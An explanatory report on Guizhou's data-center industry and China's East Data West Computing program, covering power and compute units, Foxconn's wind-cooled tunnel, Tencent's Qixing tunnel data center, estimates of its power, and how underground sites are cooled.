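# Mountain and cave data centers in Guizhou and China's East Data West Computing program

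## Guizhou's mountains and the units used to measure data centers

Guizhou is a mountainous province of 38.6 million people in southwest China. Since 2013 it has become one of the country's main locations for data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind cloud storage, online services and artificial intelligence. *算力向西 活力奔涌* (2026), an article in the provincial newspaper Guizhou Daily, reported that by August 2026 the province had 50 large data centers built or under construction, 40 of them in operation. Most are in Gui'an New Area, a development zone near the provincial capital, Guiyang. At one site there, the internet company Tencent keeps its most protected servers in five tunnels under a hill. Guizhou is also one of eight hubs of East Data West Computing, a national program that moves computing from the crowded coast to the energy-rich west. The tunnels raise the question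 of whether China could place large AI computing facilities inside rock thick enough for them to survive an attack. Official figures have to be converted before they can help answer this question, because they mix units that measure different things.

### The province

Mountains take up 92.5 percent of Guizhou, according to the provincial government's *Overview* (2026). Karst, which forms where water wears soluble rock, mostly limestone, into steep hills, caves and underground rivers, covers 61.9 percent, or about 109,000 square kilometers. Zhang Tao (2023), in *Spatial patterns and controlling factors of the evolution process of karst depressions*, counted about 256,400 natural hollows in the province. The 500-meter FAST radio telescope sits in one of them. Caves and hollows can save a builder some digging, but karst is also prone to sudden geological hazards, which Zhang Dianfa and Zou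 Yongliao described in *喀斯特地质灾害的形成条件及其环境背景* (2002).

Guizhou's climate is mild and wet. Annual temperatures average 14 to 18°C across the province, or about 15°C according to Guizhou Daily, and most regions get 1,100 to 1,300 millimeters of rain a year. Cool outside air reduces the energy a data center uses for cooling. Guizhou Daily also advertises the province's distance from earthquake belts. The large earthquakes of southwest China strike mainly in neighboring Sichuan and Yunnan, but the article is plainly promotional and cites no seismic data.

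Guizhou's electricity comes from water and coal. Seven dams on the Wujiang river have a combined capacity of 8,345 megawatts (MW), according to *贵州工业故事｜一滴水发七次电？* (2026) by the provincial broadcaster Guizhou Radio and Television. Coal reserves exceed 50 billion tons. Guizhou has sold much of its electricity to the coast for more than two decades. In 2020 it sent 50 billion kilowatt-hours to Guangdong, equivalent to a steady 5,700 MW.

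Clean sources make up 64.5 percent of Guizhou's generating capacity, according to *南方电网深化算电协同实践 护航贵州算力枢纽集群高质量发展* (2026), a report on Xinhuanet, the state news agency's website. They produce a smaller share of its electricity, because capacity measures what plants could produce at full output, and dams, wind farms and solar panels spend much of the year below it. In the first half of 2026, clean sources produced 47.1 billion of the 109.5 billion kilowatt-hours that the provincial grid dispatched, or 43 percent, according to Wang Yuzhu's *贵州新闻联播丨上半年贵州清洁能源发电量同比增长39%* (2026). The rest was thermal power, which in Guizhou means mostly coal. The clean share also depends partly on the weather. Myllyvirta and Qin, in *What drove China's historic drop in power-sector emissions?*, found that it rose more in Guizhou than in any other province in 2025, largely because of heavier rain. A dry year would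 presumably push the grid back toward coal, since data centers run day and night.

Guizhou was also very poor for a long time. Its economy ranked 25th of 31 Chinese provinces in 2017, according to an NPR report carried by WGBH (2017), and it had a disproportionate number of "left-behind children", whose parents had gone to work in distant cities. Provincial leaders picked big data as an industry that could benefit from the climate and hydropower, and the central government added incentives, including discounted electricity. The province's economic output reached 2.36 trillion yuan ($341 billion) in 2025, still only about $8,800 a person.

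### What a data center contains

A data center has four main parts. Servers, which are computers without screens, stand in racks and do the computing. A power system takes electricity from the grid through transformers that lower its voltage. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load until diesel generators start. Cooling equipment removes heat from the servers, which turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. A network connects the servers to one another and to the outside world.

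Storage sites and AI training clusters use these parts in very different proportions. A storage site keeps photographs, bank records or backups on disks. Most of that data is idle at any moment, the servers work largely independently, and a rack may draw 5 to 10 kilowatts. In an AI training cluster, thousands of chips share a single calculation and exchange results every few seconds or faster. The chips have to be close together and connected by very fast links, and one failed chip can hold up all the others.

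They also draw far more power in the same space. The first 110,000 or so chips at Colossus 2, an AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, needed about 210 MW, or 1.9 kilowatts each, according to a company filing quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company documents.) Nvidia, which makes these chips, puts 72 of them in one rack, so each rack draws more than 130 kilowatts. A tunnel with enough cooling for racks of disks would have far too little for these racks.

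### Units of power

IT power is the electrical power, in megawatts, that the computing equipment alone draws. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so the ideal is 1.0. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.15 needs 115 MW in all. In August 2026 Guizhou's grid company opened a 40-foot container of servers that sit in liquid coolant, and the company expects its PUE to be no more than 1.15. At a PUE of 1.15, about 0.87 of each kilowatt-hour reaches the computing equipment, according to Xinhuanet.

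PUE measures overhead, not size, so a single container and a vast campus can have the same PUE. It also varies with the weather, and operators tend to publish their best figure. China Telecom's Gui'an campus, for instance, has an "optimal" PUE below 1.2, but its annual average may be higher. To estimate a whole facility's power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) instead multiplies IT power by a peak PUE, which by default is about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

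Chinese project documents often give transformer capacity instead, in megavolt-amperes (MVA). One MVA can deliver at most one megawatt, and in practice less, because voltage and current in an alternating supply are slightly out of step. If a 100 MVA transformer delivers 95 MW and the site's PUE is 1.2, about 79 MW is left for computing. Spare equipment makes the gap between capacity and actual use much larger. According to Xinhuanet, transformer capacity on the 220-kilovolt network serving Gui'an is 2.6 times peak load, so treating that capacity as demand would give more than twice the actual peak.

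A steady load of 1 MW uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours in a year. China Telecom expects upgrades at its Gui'an campus to save more than 10 million kilowatt-hours annually, equivalent to a steady load of a little over 1 MW.

### Units of computing

An EFLOPS is a billion billion (10<sup>18</sup>) calculations per second. Guizhou's official total of 176 EFLOPS in August 2026 is 1.76 × 10<sup>20</sup> calculations per second. Chinese reports also use "P", short for PFLOPS, which is a thousandth of an EFLOPS. All these figures are theoretical peaks, and real workloads reach only part of them.

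EFLOPS figures mean little unless the precision of each calculation is known. Chinese AI totals usually count FP16 calculations, which use 16-bit numbers and are precise enough for most AI work. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, peaks at just under 10<sup>15</sup> FP16 calculations per second, so 1 EFLOPS is roughly a thousand H100s. The same chip does about twice as many calculations with 8-bit numbers. Supercomputer ratings normally use 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more demanding. Guizhou Daily credits the Gui'an supercomputing center with 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, or 0.013 EFLOPS. If that is a 64-bit figure, as is likely, it is not comparable to the province's 176 EFLOPS.

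"Intelligent computing" is China's official category for computing done on AI chips, as opposed to general-purpose computing and supercomputing. It accounts for more than 90 percent of Guizhou's 176 EFLOPS, or at least 158. AI machines could be a much smaller share of the province's servers, because a server with eight H100s has a peak performance on the order of a thousand times that of an ordinary server. One AI server for every hundred ordinary ones would be enough to reach 90 percent.

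That ratio is the main reason the number of servers is a poor measure of AI capacity. The electronics maker Foxconn had 6,000 servers at its Guizhou site in 2017, according to WGBH. That many ordinary servers, drawing half a kilowatt each, would need 3 MW. The same number of eight-chip AI servers, at around 10 kilowatts each, would need 60 MW and do thousands of times more AI computing.

Counting AI chips is better, but still unreliable, because the chips differ so much. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, a unit that its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one H100. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 112,000 of its Ascend chips, equal to 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). Huawei's Wuhu site has about 173,000 chips of four types, equal to 53,000 H100-equivalents.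 Epoch AI had estimated 97,000 for Wuhu until November 6, 2026, when it revised its estimate of the chip mix. The same revision lowered its estimate of the site's power by only 1 percent. Power is the more reliable measure for Chinese sites, because outsiders can often see the cooling equipment but not the chips.

### The yardstick: Colossus 2

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, and the AI company Anthropic is among its users. In September 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data center in the world, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power. On October 19, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic overtook it in power, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 still had far more computing capacity, with about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1,100 EFLOPS at FP16. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates as of early November. The last column is the second column divided by the third.

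| Data center | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 850 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 810 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 | 53,000 | 3,720 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2,100 |

A megawatt at Horinger therefore supports about 40 percent as much computing as a megawatt at Colossus 2. Converting a site's power to AI capacity requires knowing which chips it uses.

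For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Guizhou's grid dispatched an average of about 25,000 MW in the first half of 2026, so the computing equipment of Colossus 2 at full load would use just under 4 percent of that. The 946 MW figure is an estimate of capacity rather than a measurement of power use. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW for Colossus 2. SpaceXAI began clearing land in February 2025 and reached 946 MW less than 16 months later, and Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW in early 2027. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

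### Protected, hidden, or merely among mountains

A hardened facility is designed to keep working after an attack or a blast. It may have thick rock or concrete overhead, blast doors, air intakes that close against a pressure wave, and mounts that absorb shock. China's civil air defence standard sets construction grades for shelters meant to withstand bombing. How well a facility is hardened depends on the weapon used against it and on the weakest part of the system. Servers under 50 meters of rock will soon stop if their only transformer is outside and a bomb hits it. Guizhou Daily writes that the province's cave-type data centers have a design life of 100 years and that the mountain gives data a natural barrier. A design life is how long a structure should last in normal use, so it is not evidence that the structure can withstand bombing.

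Tencent's tunnels protect its servers with rock but don't keep the site secret, and local authorities advertise the company's presence. Sixth Tone's *Life Amid the Guizhou Clouds* (2022) noted that Google Earth in late 2021 still showed Apple's finished data center in Gui'an as a half-built complex. The pictures were old, and the site was not camouflaged. Large AI sites are hard to hide because they have to release their heat. Epoch AI could match 121 chillers outside Colossus 2 to about 200 MW of cooling. A tunnel would hide the server racks but not any cooling equipment left outside.

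Most of Guizhou's data centers are ordinary buildings with mountains around them, neither protected nor hidden. Apple's is a white cube that stands out against the karst, and Huawei built its campus to look like a European town. Foxconn put its servers in a gap between two mountains, but it did so for the wind, which cools them.

The confusion has some historical basis, because Guizhou's mountains did serve as a refuge. Factories, universities and cultural relics moved there from the occupied coast during the war with Japan. In the 1960s, when Mao Zedong feared war with the Soviet Union and the United States, the province became a center of the Third Front, a campaign to relocate defense and other vital industries to the interior. Much of the safety Guizhou offered then came from distance, which protects far better against an invading army than against a long-range missile.

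## 2013 to 2020: the first data centers and the tunnels dug by Foxconn and Tencent

China's three state-owned telecom operators built the first large data centers in Guizhou. China Telecom started work on its Gui'an campus in October 2013, and China Unicom and China Mobile followed two months later, according to *聚焦2026数博会｜东数西算，贵州算明白了三件事* (2026), by the provincial outlet Tianyan News. But Mu Jianxin (2026) writes in *聚焦2026数博会｜“中国数谷”的十二年之变* that China Telecom and China Unicom broke ground on December 16, 2013, in snow and freezing rain, and Guizhou Daily dates the start to 2014. Perhaps site work began in the autumn, the groundbreaking ceremony took place in December, and most of the construction followed the next year.

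### How Guizhou attracted data centers

Provincial officials had to visit the three operators repeatedly to persuade them, and the companies eventually planned to invest 15 billion yuan in sites for more than 100,000 racks and more than 2 million servers. Jiefei Liu, a technology reporter in Beijing, gives a similar total of 14 billion yuan: 7 billion from China Telecom, 5 billion from China Unicom and 2 billion from China Mobile.

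Those server numbers were plans, and the actual numbers stayed far lower for years. At the end of 2022, Guiyang and Gui'an had 18 data centers running or under construction. According to Mu, they contained 85,000 racks and 300,000 servers that were switched on. The operators alone had originally planned nearly seven times as many servers.

Guizhou adopted big data as an official strategy in 2014. It published an industry plan for 2014 to 2020, started a shared cloud platform for government departments, and held a promotional event in Beijing that produced more than 70 billion yuan of agreements in one day. The same year, the government combined parts of Guiyang and the neighboring city of Anshun to create the 1,795-square-kilometer Gui'an New Area, China's eighth national-level new area, according to Hayashi Hideyuki (2020), who visited for the Shanghai office of Japan's Aichi Prefecture.

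In 2015 the industry ministry approved Guiyang and Gui'an as a base for the big data industry, and President Xi Jinping visited Gui'an. A data exchange opened in Guiyang that year, and the city held its first annual big data expo. In February 2016 the central government approved Guizhou as the country's first national big data pilot zone. Some accounts date the pilot zone to 2014, when the province began its own campaign.

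Money mattered at least as much as official status. Caixin Global's *Backwater Province's Big Bet on Big Data* (2018) credits large tax and land incentives with helping to win over Tencent, Apple and Huawei. Cheap electricity was another attraction. In Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023), Jiao Delu, chief engineer of the provincial big data administration, put the saving on electricity bills at about 58 percent compared with the southeast coast, or 130 million yuan ($18.6 million) a year for every 10,000 standard racks. Companies could get all of these benefits without putting servers underground, and almost all of them built above ground.

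The e-commerce group Alibaba signed a framework agreement with the province in 2014. Data transmission, software and information technology services in the province received 18 billion yuan in investment in 2017, nearly 70 percent more than the year before. On February 28, 2018, Apple handed its Chinese iCloud operations to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the provincial government. Gary Zhexi Zhang's essay on Guizhou's data industry, *Small and Close or Big and Far Away* (2024), links the handover to a 2017 law that required companies to keep Chinese users' data in China.

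After touring the industry's showroom in Guiyang in 2016, a reporter for International Business Times called it "a digital Potemkin village". Actual business did lag well behind the announcements, although the description was too harsh as a forecast. By late 2018 the Guiyang data exchange claimed more than 2,000 members but had handled only a little over 300 million yuan ($43 million) of transactions in three years.

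The early data centers also mostly stored data and did little computing. Guizhou's official total computing capacity was 0.84 EFLOPS when China's 2021–2025 plan began, less than the peak performance of a thousand H100 chips. Both of the province's tunnel projects date from this early period.

### Foxconn's green tunnel

Foxconn built the first data center in Guizhou to be described as a tunnel. DIGITIMES's *Foxconn builds green tunnel-like data center in southwestern China* reported its unveiling in July 2014. The data center was part of a new Foxconn industrial park that also had facilities for food safety testing, glass research and phone recycling.

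The tunnel has room for 12 container data centers with 504 servers each, or 6,048 servers in all. Each container is a complete server room in a steel box, which Foxconn could fit out elsewhere and bring to the site. DIGITIMES reported that Foxconn said the design used 30 to 35 percent less power than an average data center and needed no extra air conditioning. Guiyang's government was already looking for sites for two more such tunnels.

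The servers stand in the windy gap between two mountains, so the word "tunnel" is misleading. Anthony Kuhn (2018), who went inside in 2017, reported for NPR in *Southwest Chinese Province Is Now Leading China's Tech Ambitions* that air moves through the gap at 2 to 3 meters per second. Neither Kuhn nor Ray Chan, who designed the center, mentioned boring through rock, blast doors or any other protection. The mountains shelter the servers from the sides at most, so only the tunnel's own roof would protect them from a bomb falling from above.

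Accounts of the location differ too. DIGITIMES places the tunnel in Guiyang. A photo caption in Cai's *Can China's poorest province achieve its dream* places it in Anshun, on an 11.5-acre (4.7-hectare) site. Since Gui'an New Area includes land from both cities, these are probably two descriptions of the same place.

Foxconn's server count is better supported than most from this period. The 2014 figure of 6,048 servers was a capacity, but in 2017 Kuhn reported about 6,000 servers in place. At 0.3 to 0.5 kW per server, they would draw about 2 to 3 MW. No later report mentions the two further tunnels that Guiyang wanted, and they may never have gone beyond the search for sites.

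### Digging Tencent's tunnels

Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, went much further by putting the server rooms of its Gui'an Qixing ("seven stars") Data Center inside a hill about 100 meters high. South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* described the site from footage on the state broadcaster CCTV. Five entrances on one side of the hill, each about 15 meters high and divided into two floors, lead to more than 30,000 square meters of tunnel halls.

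The engineering record suggests that Tencent's tunnels were cut through solid rock. Guiyang Municipal People's Government's *Gui'an data center wins Tien-yow Jeme Civil Engineering Prize* (2024) describes excavated chambers and names a provincial transport design institute as the designer. The project was the only winner in the prize's tunnel engineering category. Many other descriptions suggest or say directly that Tencent moved into existing caves, and the trade publication DatacenterDynamics wrote that the company had combined new excavation with natural caves. The Chinese term for this kind of facility, 洞库 (*dongku*), is usually translated as "cave depot" but covers both artificial and natural chambers.

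The published dimensions allow a rough estimate of each tunnel's length. If the 30,000 square meters count both floors, each of the five tunnels has about 6,000 square meters of floor space on a footprint of 3,000. Assuming each tunnel is as wide as it is high, which is a guess, it would be some 200 meters long. That is closer to a short stretch of highway tunnel than to a large cavern, which fits the choice of a transport institute to design the tunnels.

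Work began in June 2017 according to the South China Morning Post, or in September according to the Guiyang Municipal People's Government's *Gui'an's Tencent Qixing Data Center wins National Quality Engineering Award* (2024). The builders finished excavating within four months. Assuming each tunnel is 200 meters long, they advanced about 50 meters a month in each, which is not unusual for drilling and blasting. Trial operation began on May 28, 2018, only half a year after the first blast, according to Mu.

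The Guiyang government says construction of the center ended in July 2020, so the 2018 trial probably used only some of the halls. Hayashi gives 2019 as the start of operations. These dates are compatible if Tencent opened the site in stages.

Gui'an Industrial Development Holding Group, a local developer, led construction of the center, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, installed the electrical and mechanical systems in the tunnels. Vertiv's case study *腾讯贵安七星T-Block数据中心* explains that the halls were fitted out so fast because Tencent used T-block, its own system of factory-built power, cooling and server modules that workers join on site.

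Blasting leaves uneven tunnel walls, and a module that is slightly too large will not fit. Vertiv therefore scanned the excavated tunnels with lasers to get their true dimensions and designed the equipment in a three-dimensional model. It chose a container size that suited the racks, the tunnels and the limits on road transport. Factories installed power supplies, switchgear and server racks in the containers, which kept most of the electrical work out of the cramped, damp new tunnels. Crews then stacked the containers inside the hill.

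According to Vertiv, the site has three parts: the tunnels, an expansion data center outside the hill, and an area for research offices and staff housing. This division explains much of the confusion over Qixing's size.

### Concealment, protection and security

Tencent intended the site for its most valuable data. Its founder and chairman, Ma Huateng (Pony Ma), called it the safest data center in China and said the company was digging into two hills. Published descriptions of the finished tunnels mention only one hill, so Tencent may have planned the second for a later phase. Shine's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou* reports that Tencent designed the center as a disaster recovery backup, which keeps copies of data that the company could use to restore its services if other sites failed.

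A backup is easier to protect than a running service. Disks keep their data without power, so an attack that cut the electricity or blocked the air supply would not necessarily destroy it. An AI training cluster, however, would stop within minutes once its batteries ran down or its cooling failed.

Vertiv sums up the design as high concealment, high protection and high security.

**Concealment** means the center sits among mountains, with all its core equipment inside the tunnels and no staff needed for daily operation. Ma also said that mountains could hide a data center's physical structure. Xinhua wrote that from a distance the greenery makes the site look like natural caves. In October 2020, however, Hayashi found that the five openings stood out even from the main road. Tencent itself publicized the site, introducing it on April 1, 2018, with a joke video about an "AI goose factory"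 ("goose factory" is a Chinese nickname for the company), and CCTV later broadcast the construction work.

CCTV reported that the large red metal gates at the entrances met the highest level of the civil air defence standard. Vertiv wrote more modestly that the center as a whole had a "high grade" of protection. The standard has numbered grades that correspond to specific blast loads, but neither CCTV nor Vertiv gave a number. The gates were probably designed to withstand a blast, but nobody outside the project can tell how strong a blast.

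Zhu Hua, then technical director of Tencent's data centers, called Qixing China's first "ultra-high-grade" data center, and arguably the safest in the world. China's usual data center grades run from A down to C, so the center's designers or owners apparently added the "ultra-high" category. Guizhou Daily reported in June 2026 that the center has "level 9" earthquake protection. This presumably refers to intensity 9 on China's scale of local ground shaking, which would not mean that the halls could survive any magnitude-9 earthquake.

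The rock gives more protection, though less than the height of the hill suggests. A 15-meter-high tunnel at the foot of a 100-meter hill would have at most 85 meters of rock above it, and only directly under the summit. Hayashi saw the openings partway up the slope, so there is less rock above the tunnels. The rock also gets thinner toward the entrances.

The halls' need for outside air for cooling weakens the protection further. Hayashi found ventilation equipment filling the entrances, while the 2018 footage showed metal gates, so Tencent may have placed the equipment in front of the gates or behind them. In either case, closing the gates completely would presumably cut off most of that air. The builders also dug wide vertical shafts to let hot air rise out of the hill. A blast could enter through any shaft that lacks a blast valve, a device that closes when a pressure wave reaches it,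 and the published descriptions don't mention any such valves.

Less is known about the power system. Vertiv put power supplies and switchgear in the tunnel containers, so these are under the hill. Vertiv does not say where the main transformers or any diesel generators are, or how generator exhaust would leave a sealed tunnel. The known facts describe well-protected server rooms but don't establish that the center could keep running during an attack.

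For **security**, Tencent installed facial recognition at the entrances, infrared robots that patrol around the clock, an anti-drone system, and defenses at the network, machine and service levels. DatacenterDynamics wrote that drones would guard the site, but Vertiv describes a system for keeping drones out. These measures would help against burglars, spies and cybercriminals but do little against a missile strike.

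### Conflicting figures for the site

Published server counts for Qixing differ by a factor of 80, and investment figures differ by a factor of about 6. Most of the contradictions arise because some figures cover only the tunnels, others the whole campus, and others the long-term plan.

| Quantity | Figure | Reported by | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 50,000 | Guiyang Municipal People's Government, Xinhua, Hayashi | Capacity of the tunnel halls |
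| Servers | 300,000 | Liu, Xinhua, Mu | Planned capacity of the whole campus |
| Servers | 600,000 | DatacenterDynamics | Huawei's planned data center nearby |
| Servers | 4 million | Hayashi | A distant plan or an error |
| Land | 47 hectares | Liu, Xinhua | Campus, perhaps with a narrower boundary |
| Land | 51 to 52 hectares | South China Morning Post, Shine, Vertiv, Guiyang Municipal People's Government | Whole campus |
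| Land | 62 hectares | Hayashi | Campus after three planned phases |
| Investment | 820 million yuan | Guiyang Municipal People's Government | Tunnel project, probably without servers |
| Investment | 5 billion yuan | Hayashi | All three planned phases |

The most credible figure for the tunnels is 50,000 servers. The Guiyang government gives this number along with the built area of 30,000 square meters, and the South China Morning Post's "tens of thousands" is consistent with it. Xinhua puts one-sixth of the campus's 300,000 servers in the five tunnels, which also gives 50,000. This figure is a capacity, however, and none of these sources reports how many servers Tencent has installed.

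The figure of 300,000 servers is Tencent's plan for the campus. Liu wrote in 2018 that the company expected to reach it, and Mu still called it a plan in 2026. Tencent cannot have reached it by the end of 2022, because all the data centers in Guiyang and Gui'an together had only 300,000 servers switched on then, and Huawei and the three telecom operators accounted for some of them. Gary Zhexi Zhang, citing Xinhua, writes in an essay that all 300,000 are inside the hill, but the Xinhua article puts only 50,000 there. Tencent's plan therefore places the other 250,000 in buildings outside the hill.

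The 600,000 figure in DatacenterDynamics' article on Qixing refers to Huawei's plans next door, not to Tencent.

Hayashi presented 4 million servers as a long-term goal, and the number cannot be what was already installed. Tencent's cloud business had deployed just over 2 million servers worldwide by October 29, 2026, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯：全球已部署超200万台服务器* (2026). At 0.3 to 0.5 kilowatts each, 4 million servers would need 1,200 to 2,000 MW, more than the 946 MW of Colossus 2. The local officials who showed Hayashi around may have been optimistic. He could also have mistakenly added a zero to 400,000, a figure much closer to the other accounts.

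The differences in reported land area are the smallest problem. Chinese documents measure land in mu, each one-fifteenth of a hectare. Vertiv's 770 mu is therefore 51.3 hectares, which matches Shine's 513,000 square meters. The 47-hectare figure may exclude roads or land set aside for later, and Hayashi's 928 mu includes all three phases.

The Guiyang government reports the 820 million yuan alongside the area of the entire campus, which makes the campus look very cheap. The sum works out to 16,400 yuan, or a little over $2,000, for each of the 50,000 server places in the tunnels. An ordinary data center server alone usually costs more than that. The 820 million yuan therefore probably paid for the excavation, the structure and some or all of the power and cooling equipment, with Tencent buying the servers separately.

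### Estimating the tunnels' power

None of these sources gives the site's power in megawatts. Baxtel's *Tencent*, a page in a commercial directory of data centers, has a field for it, but the number is not public. The page also gives 2023 as the year of construction, five years after trial operation began, so its power figure may not be reliable either.

A general-purpose server of the kind cloud companies used around 2018 draws roughly 0.3 to 0.5 kilowatts in normal operation, so the 50,000 servers in the tunnel halls would draw an estimated 15 to 25 MW of IT power. At the center's reported PUE of about 1.1, the total would be 17 to 28 MW.

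This estimate assumes that the halls are full, that most of the machines are ordinary servers and that network equipment adds little. If Tencent filled only half of the places, the load would be half as large. If it uses many servers packed with disks, or has replaced some of the originals with AI machines, the average per server would be higher. Vertiv does mention cooling for high-density racks. But the halls' power and cooling limit the total load, so changing the machines would not raise it much unless Tencent also rebuilt both systems.

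The tunnels' floor area is consistent with the estimate. About 3,000 racks at 7 kW each would draw 21 MW, and the tunnels have 10 square meters of floor per rack, including aisles and equipment, which is ample for a storage site.

Another check is the electricity saving reported by Guizhou Daily, which wrote that the center's low PUE saves 40 million yuan a year, apparently compared with the national average. Xinhua gives 1.73 as the average for new Chinese data centers, so the center's PUE of 1.1 is 0.63 lower. Each megawatt of IT power would then save about 5.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed electricity price of 0.35 to 0.50 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a saving of 40 million yuan implies 14 to 21 MW of IT power. Whoever calculated the saving may have started from the same 50,000 servers, but the result still makes an error of a factor of five or ten unlikely.

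The tunnel halls therefore have about 2 percent of the power of Colossus 2. The full campus of 300,000 servers would need 90 to 150 MW, but the buildings outside the hill would use 75 to 125 MW of that. Using the campus figure to estimate China's protected computing would overstate it by a factor of about six.

### Other tunnel and cave data centers in Guizhou

Qixing is the only data center in Guizhou that published accounts clearly place inside excavated rock. Foxconn's green tunnel is the only other operating site with "tunnel" in its name. China Daily (2024) counted 20 data centers in Gui'an and described one, built by Gui'an Industrial Development Holding, as cave-style. In August 2026, Tianyan News still used Qixing as its example of a cave-style data center.

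In March 2018, a provincial government social media account confirmed that Huawei also planned to build a data center in karst caves. CCTV's report that year showed a nearby hill where work had not visibly started. Huawei's large Gui'an campus, which opened commercially in December 2021, is on the surface, and there is no documented Huawei cave data center in the province. The company may have dropped the cave plan, or the early reports may have misunderstood it.

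Some government facilities are harder to rule out as underground sites. The central bank's clearing system, the market regulator, the water resources ministry and the public security ministry have agreed to place data centers or backup sites in Guizhou. Tianyan News does not describe any of them as underground. The inventory covers only what companies and officials have chosen to disclose, so it would probably omit any military or classified facility.

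The province now wants more cave depots. Its big data administration was surveying possible sites in June 2026, according to Guizhou Daily. Guizhou has about 1.258 million hilltops by the newspaper's count, and around 230 air-raid tunnels left over from the Third Front. About 150 of these tunnels could be reused. Converting one would cost around 40 percent as much as building a new cave depot and take 12 months less.

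Guizhou Daily also imagines a scenario of ten conversions by 2030, with 200,000 standard racks and 400,000 servers, but names no site, builder or budget. The figures seem inconsistent, because they allow only two servers per rack. Chinese statistics normally count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so 200,000 racks would mean 500 MW, while 400,000 ordinary servers would draw only 120 to 200 MW. Each conversion would have to hold an average of 40,000 servers, which would take 24,000 square meters of floor at Qixing's density. The article gives no dimensions for the old tunnels. Shelters dug for people are often narrow, so many might need enough widening to reduce the savings.

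The reasons for building underground may be changing. Guizhou Daily introduced the survey with an argument about protection. It cited an outage at Amazon's cloud facilities in the Middle East in March 2026 and argued that outdoor air conditioners, diesel generators and gas turbines are more fragile than people had thought. China National Radio reported in November 2026 that the province's digital development plan for 2026 to 2030 also promotes cave depots, but as a measure for low-carbon computing, along with energy-saving technology and the reuse of waste heat.

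## How a data center inside a mountain is cooled

Servers produce as much heat underground as they do above ground. If the computing equipment in Tencent's tunnels draws 15 to 25 MW, that much heat has to leave the hill, day and night. Outside air and evaporating water do nearly all the cooling, and the rock contributes about 1 percent, although Guizhou Daily attributes the center's low electricity use to the constant temperature inside the mountain. An underground site can therefore grow only if its builders can get more air or water in and out of the hill.

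### From the chip to the open air

Tencent's tunnels use indirect evaporative cooling, in which indoor and outdoor air pass through the same heat exchanger without mixing. Huawei's *New-Generation Intelligent Indirect Evaporative Cooling Solution White Paper* explains how such units work in general, and those in the tunnels presumably follow the same sequence:

1. Small fans in each server pull in cool air at the front of the rack and blow it over metal fins attached to the chips. The air comes out of the back roughly 12°C warmer.
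2. The warm air collects in the hot aisle, a closed corridor between two rows of racks that keeps it away from the cool supply.
3. Ducts take the warm air to a heat exchanger, where it flows along one side of thin metal or polymer walls.
4. Other fans pull filtered outdoor air along the far side of the walls and absorb the heat. If the outdoor air is too warm, a pump sprays water over that side. Each liter that evaporates takes up about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat.
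5. The indoor air, now cool, returns to the racks. The outdoor air, now warm and often damp, leaves through an exhaust shaft.

In cool weather only the fans run. The spray starts when the temperature rises, and on the hottest days a compressor, like the one in a household refrigerator, removes the remaining heat. The compressor uses far more power than the fans, so the annual electricity bill depends largely on how many hours it runs.

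Gui'an's climate keeps that number low. *Experimental and Numerical Investigation on Thermal Performance of Data Center* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a summer maximum of 34°C and fewer than 600 hours a year above 27°C, the top of the recommended range for air entering servers. Gui'an exceeds that limit less than 7 percent of the time, but Tencent expected outside air to cool its site for only 70 percent of the year, according to DatacenterDynamics. Most of the gap is probably because outdoor air has to be several degrees cooler than the indoor air it is used to produce.

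Evaporation helps less in Guizhou than in a dry climate. Evaporating water can cool only to the wet-bulb temperature, and Tibetol (2026) notes that Guizhou's air is damper than Lhasa's. According to Huawei, the spray does little in hot, humid weather, and it adds resistance that the fans must overcome. Yi, Xu and colleagues tested a possible remedy under Gui'an's summer conditions, combining evaporation with a material that stores heat as it changes phase (*Experimental investigation on evaporative cooling coupled phase change energy storage technology*).

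Sources disagree about how Tencent's system works. Vertiv, the best source for the tunnels, says it installed indirect evaporative units in them, and Xinhua reported that the design protects the equipment from outside air. But Lan and colleagues write that Tencent and Huawei both use walls of fans in Gui'an to blow outdoor air directly into the server rooms, and Hayashi also wrote that outside air passes through the tunnels. Lan and colleagues may have been describing Tencent's buildings outside the hill.

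### Foxconn's wind-driven tunnel

Foxconn's green tunnel skips most of these steps because wind carries away the servers' heat without air conditioning. This accounts for the 30 to 35 percent power saving that DIGITIMES reported.

White's *How Apple Manufacturer Foxconn Plans to Go Green* gives a slightly more modest target. Air conditioning usually takes 35 percent of a data center's electricity, and Foxconn aimed to cut that share to 10 percent. With everything else unchanged, total use would fall by 28 percent and the PUE would be at least 1.11. A saving of 35 percent would require using no energy for cooling. Both figures come from Foxconn and date from when the industrial park was new, so neither is based on a full year of operation.

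Kuhn and WGBH place Foxconn's tunnel between two mountains. White writes that Foxconn had bored it through a hill, but this account is less reliable because the park was still under construction when White described it.

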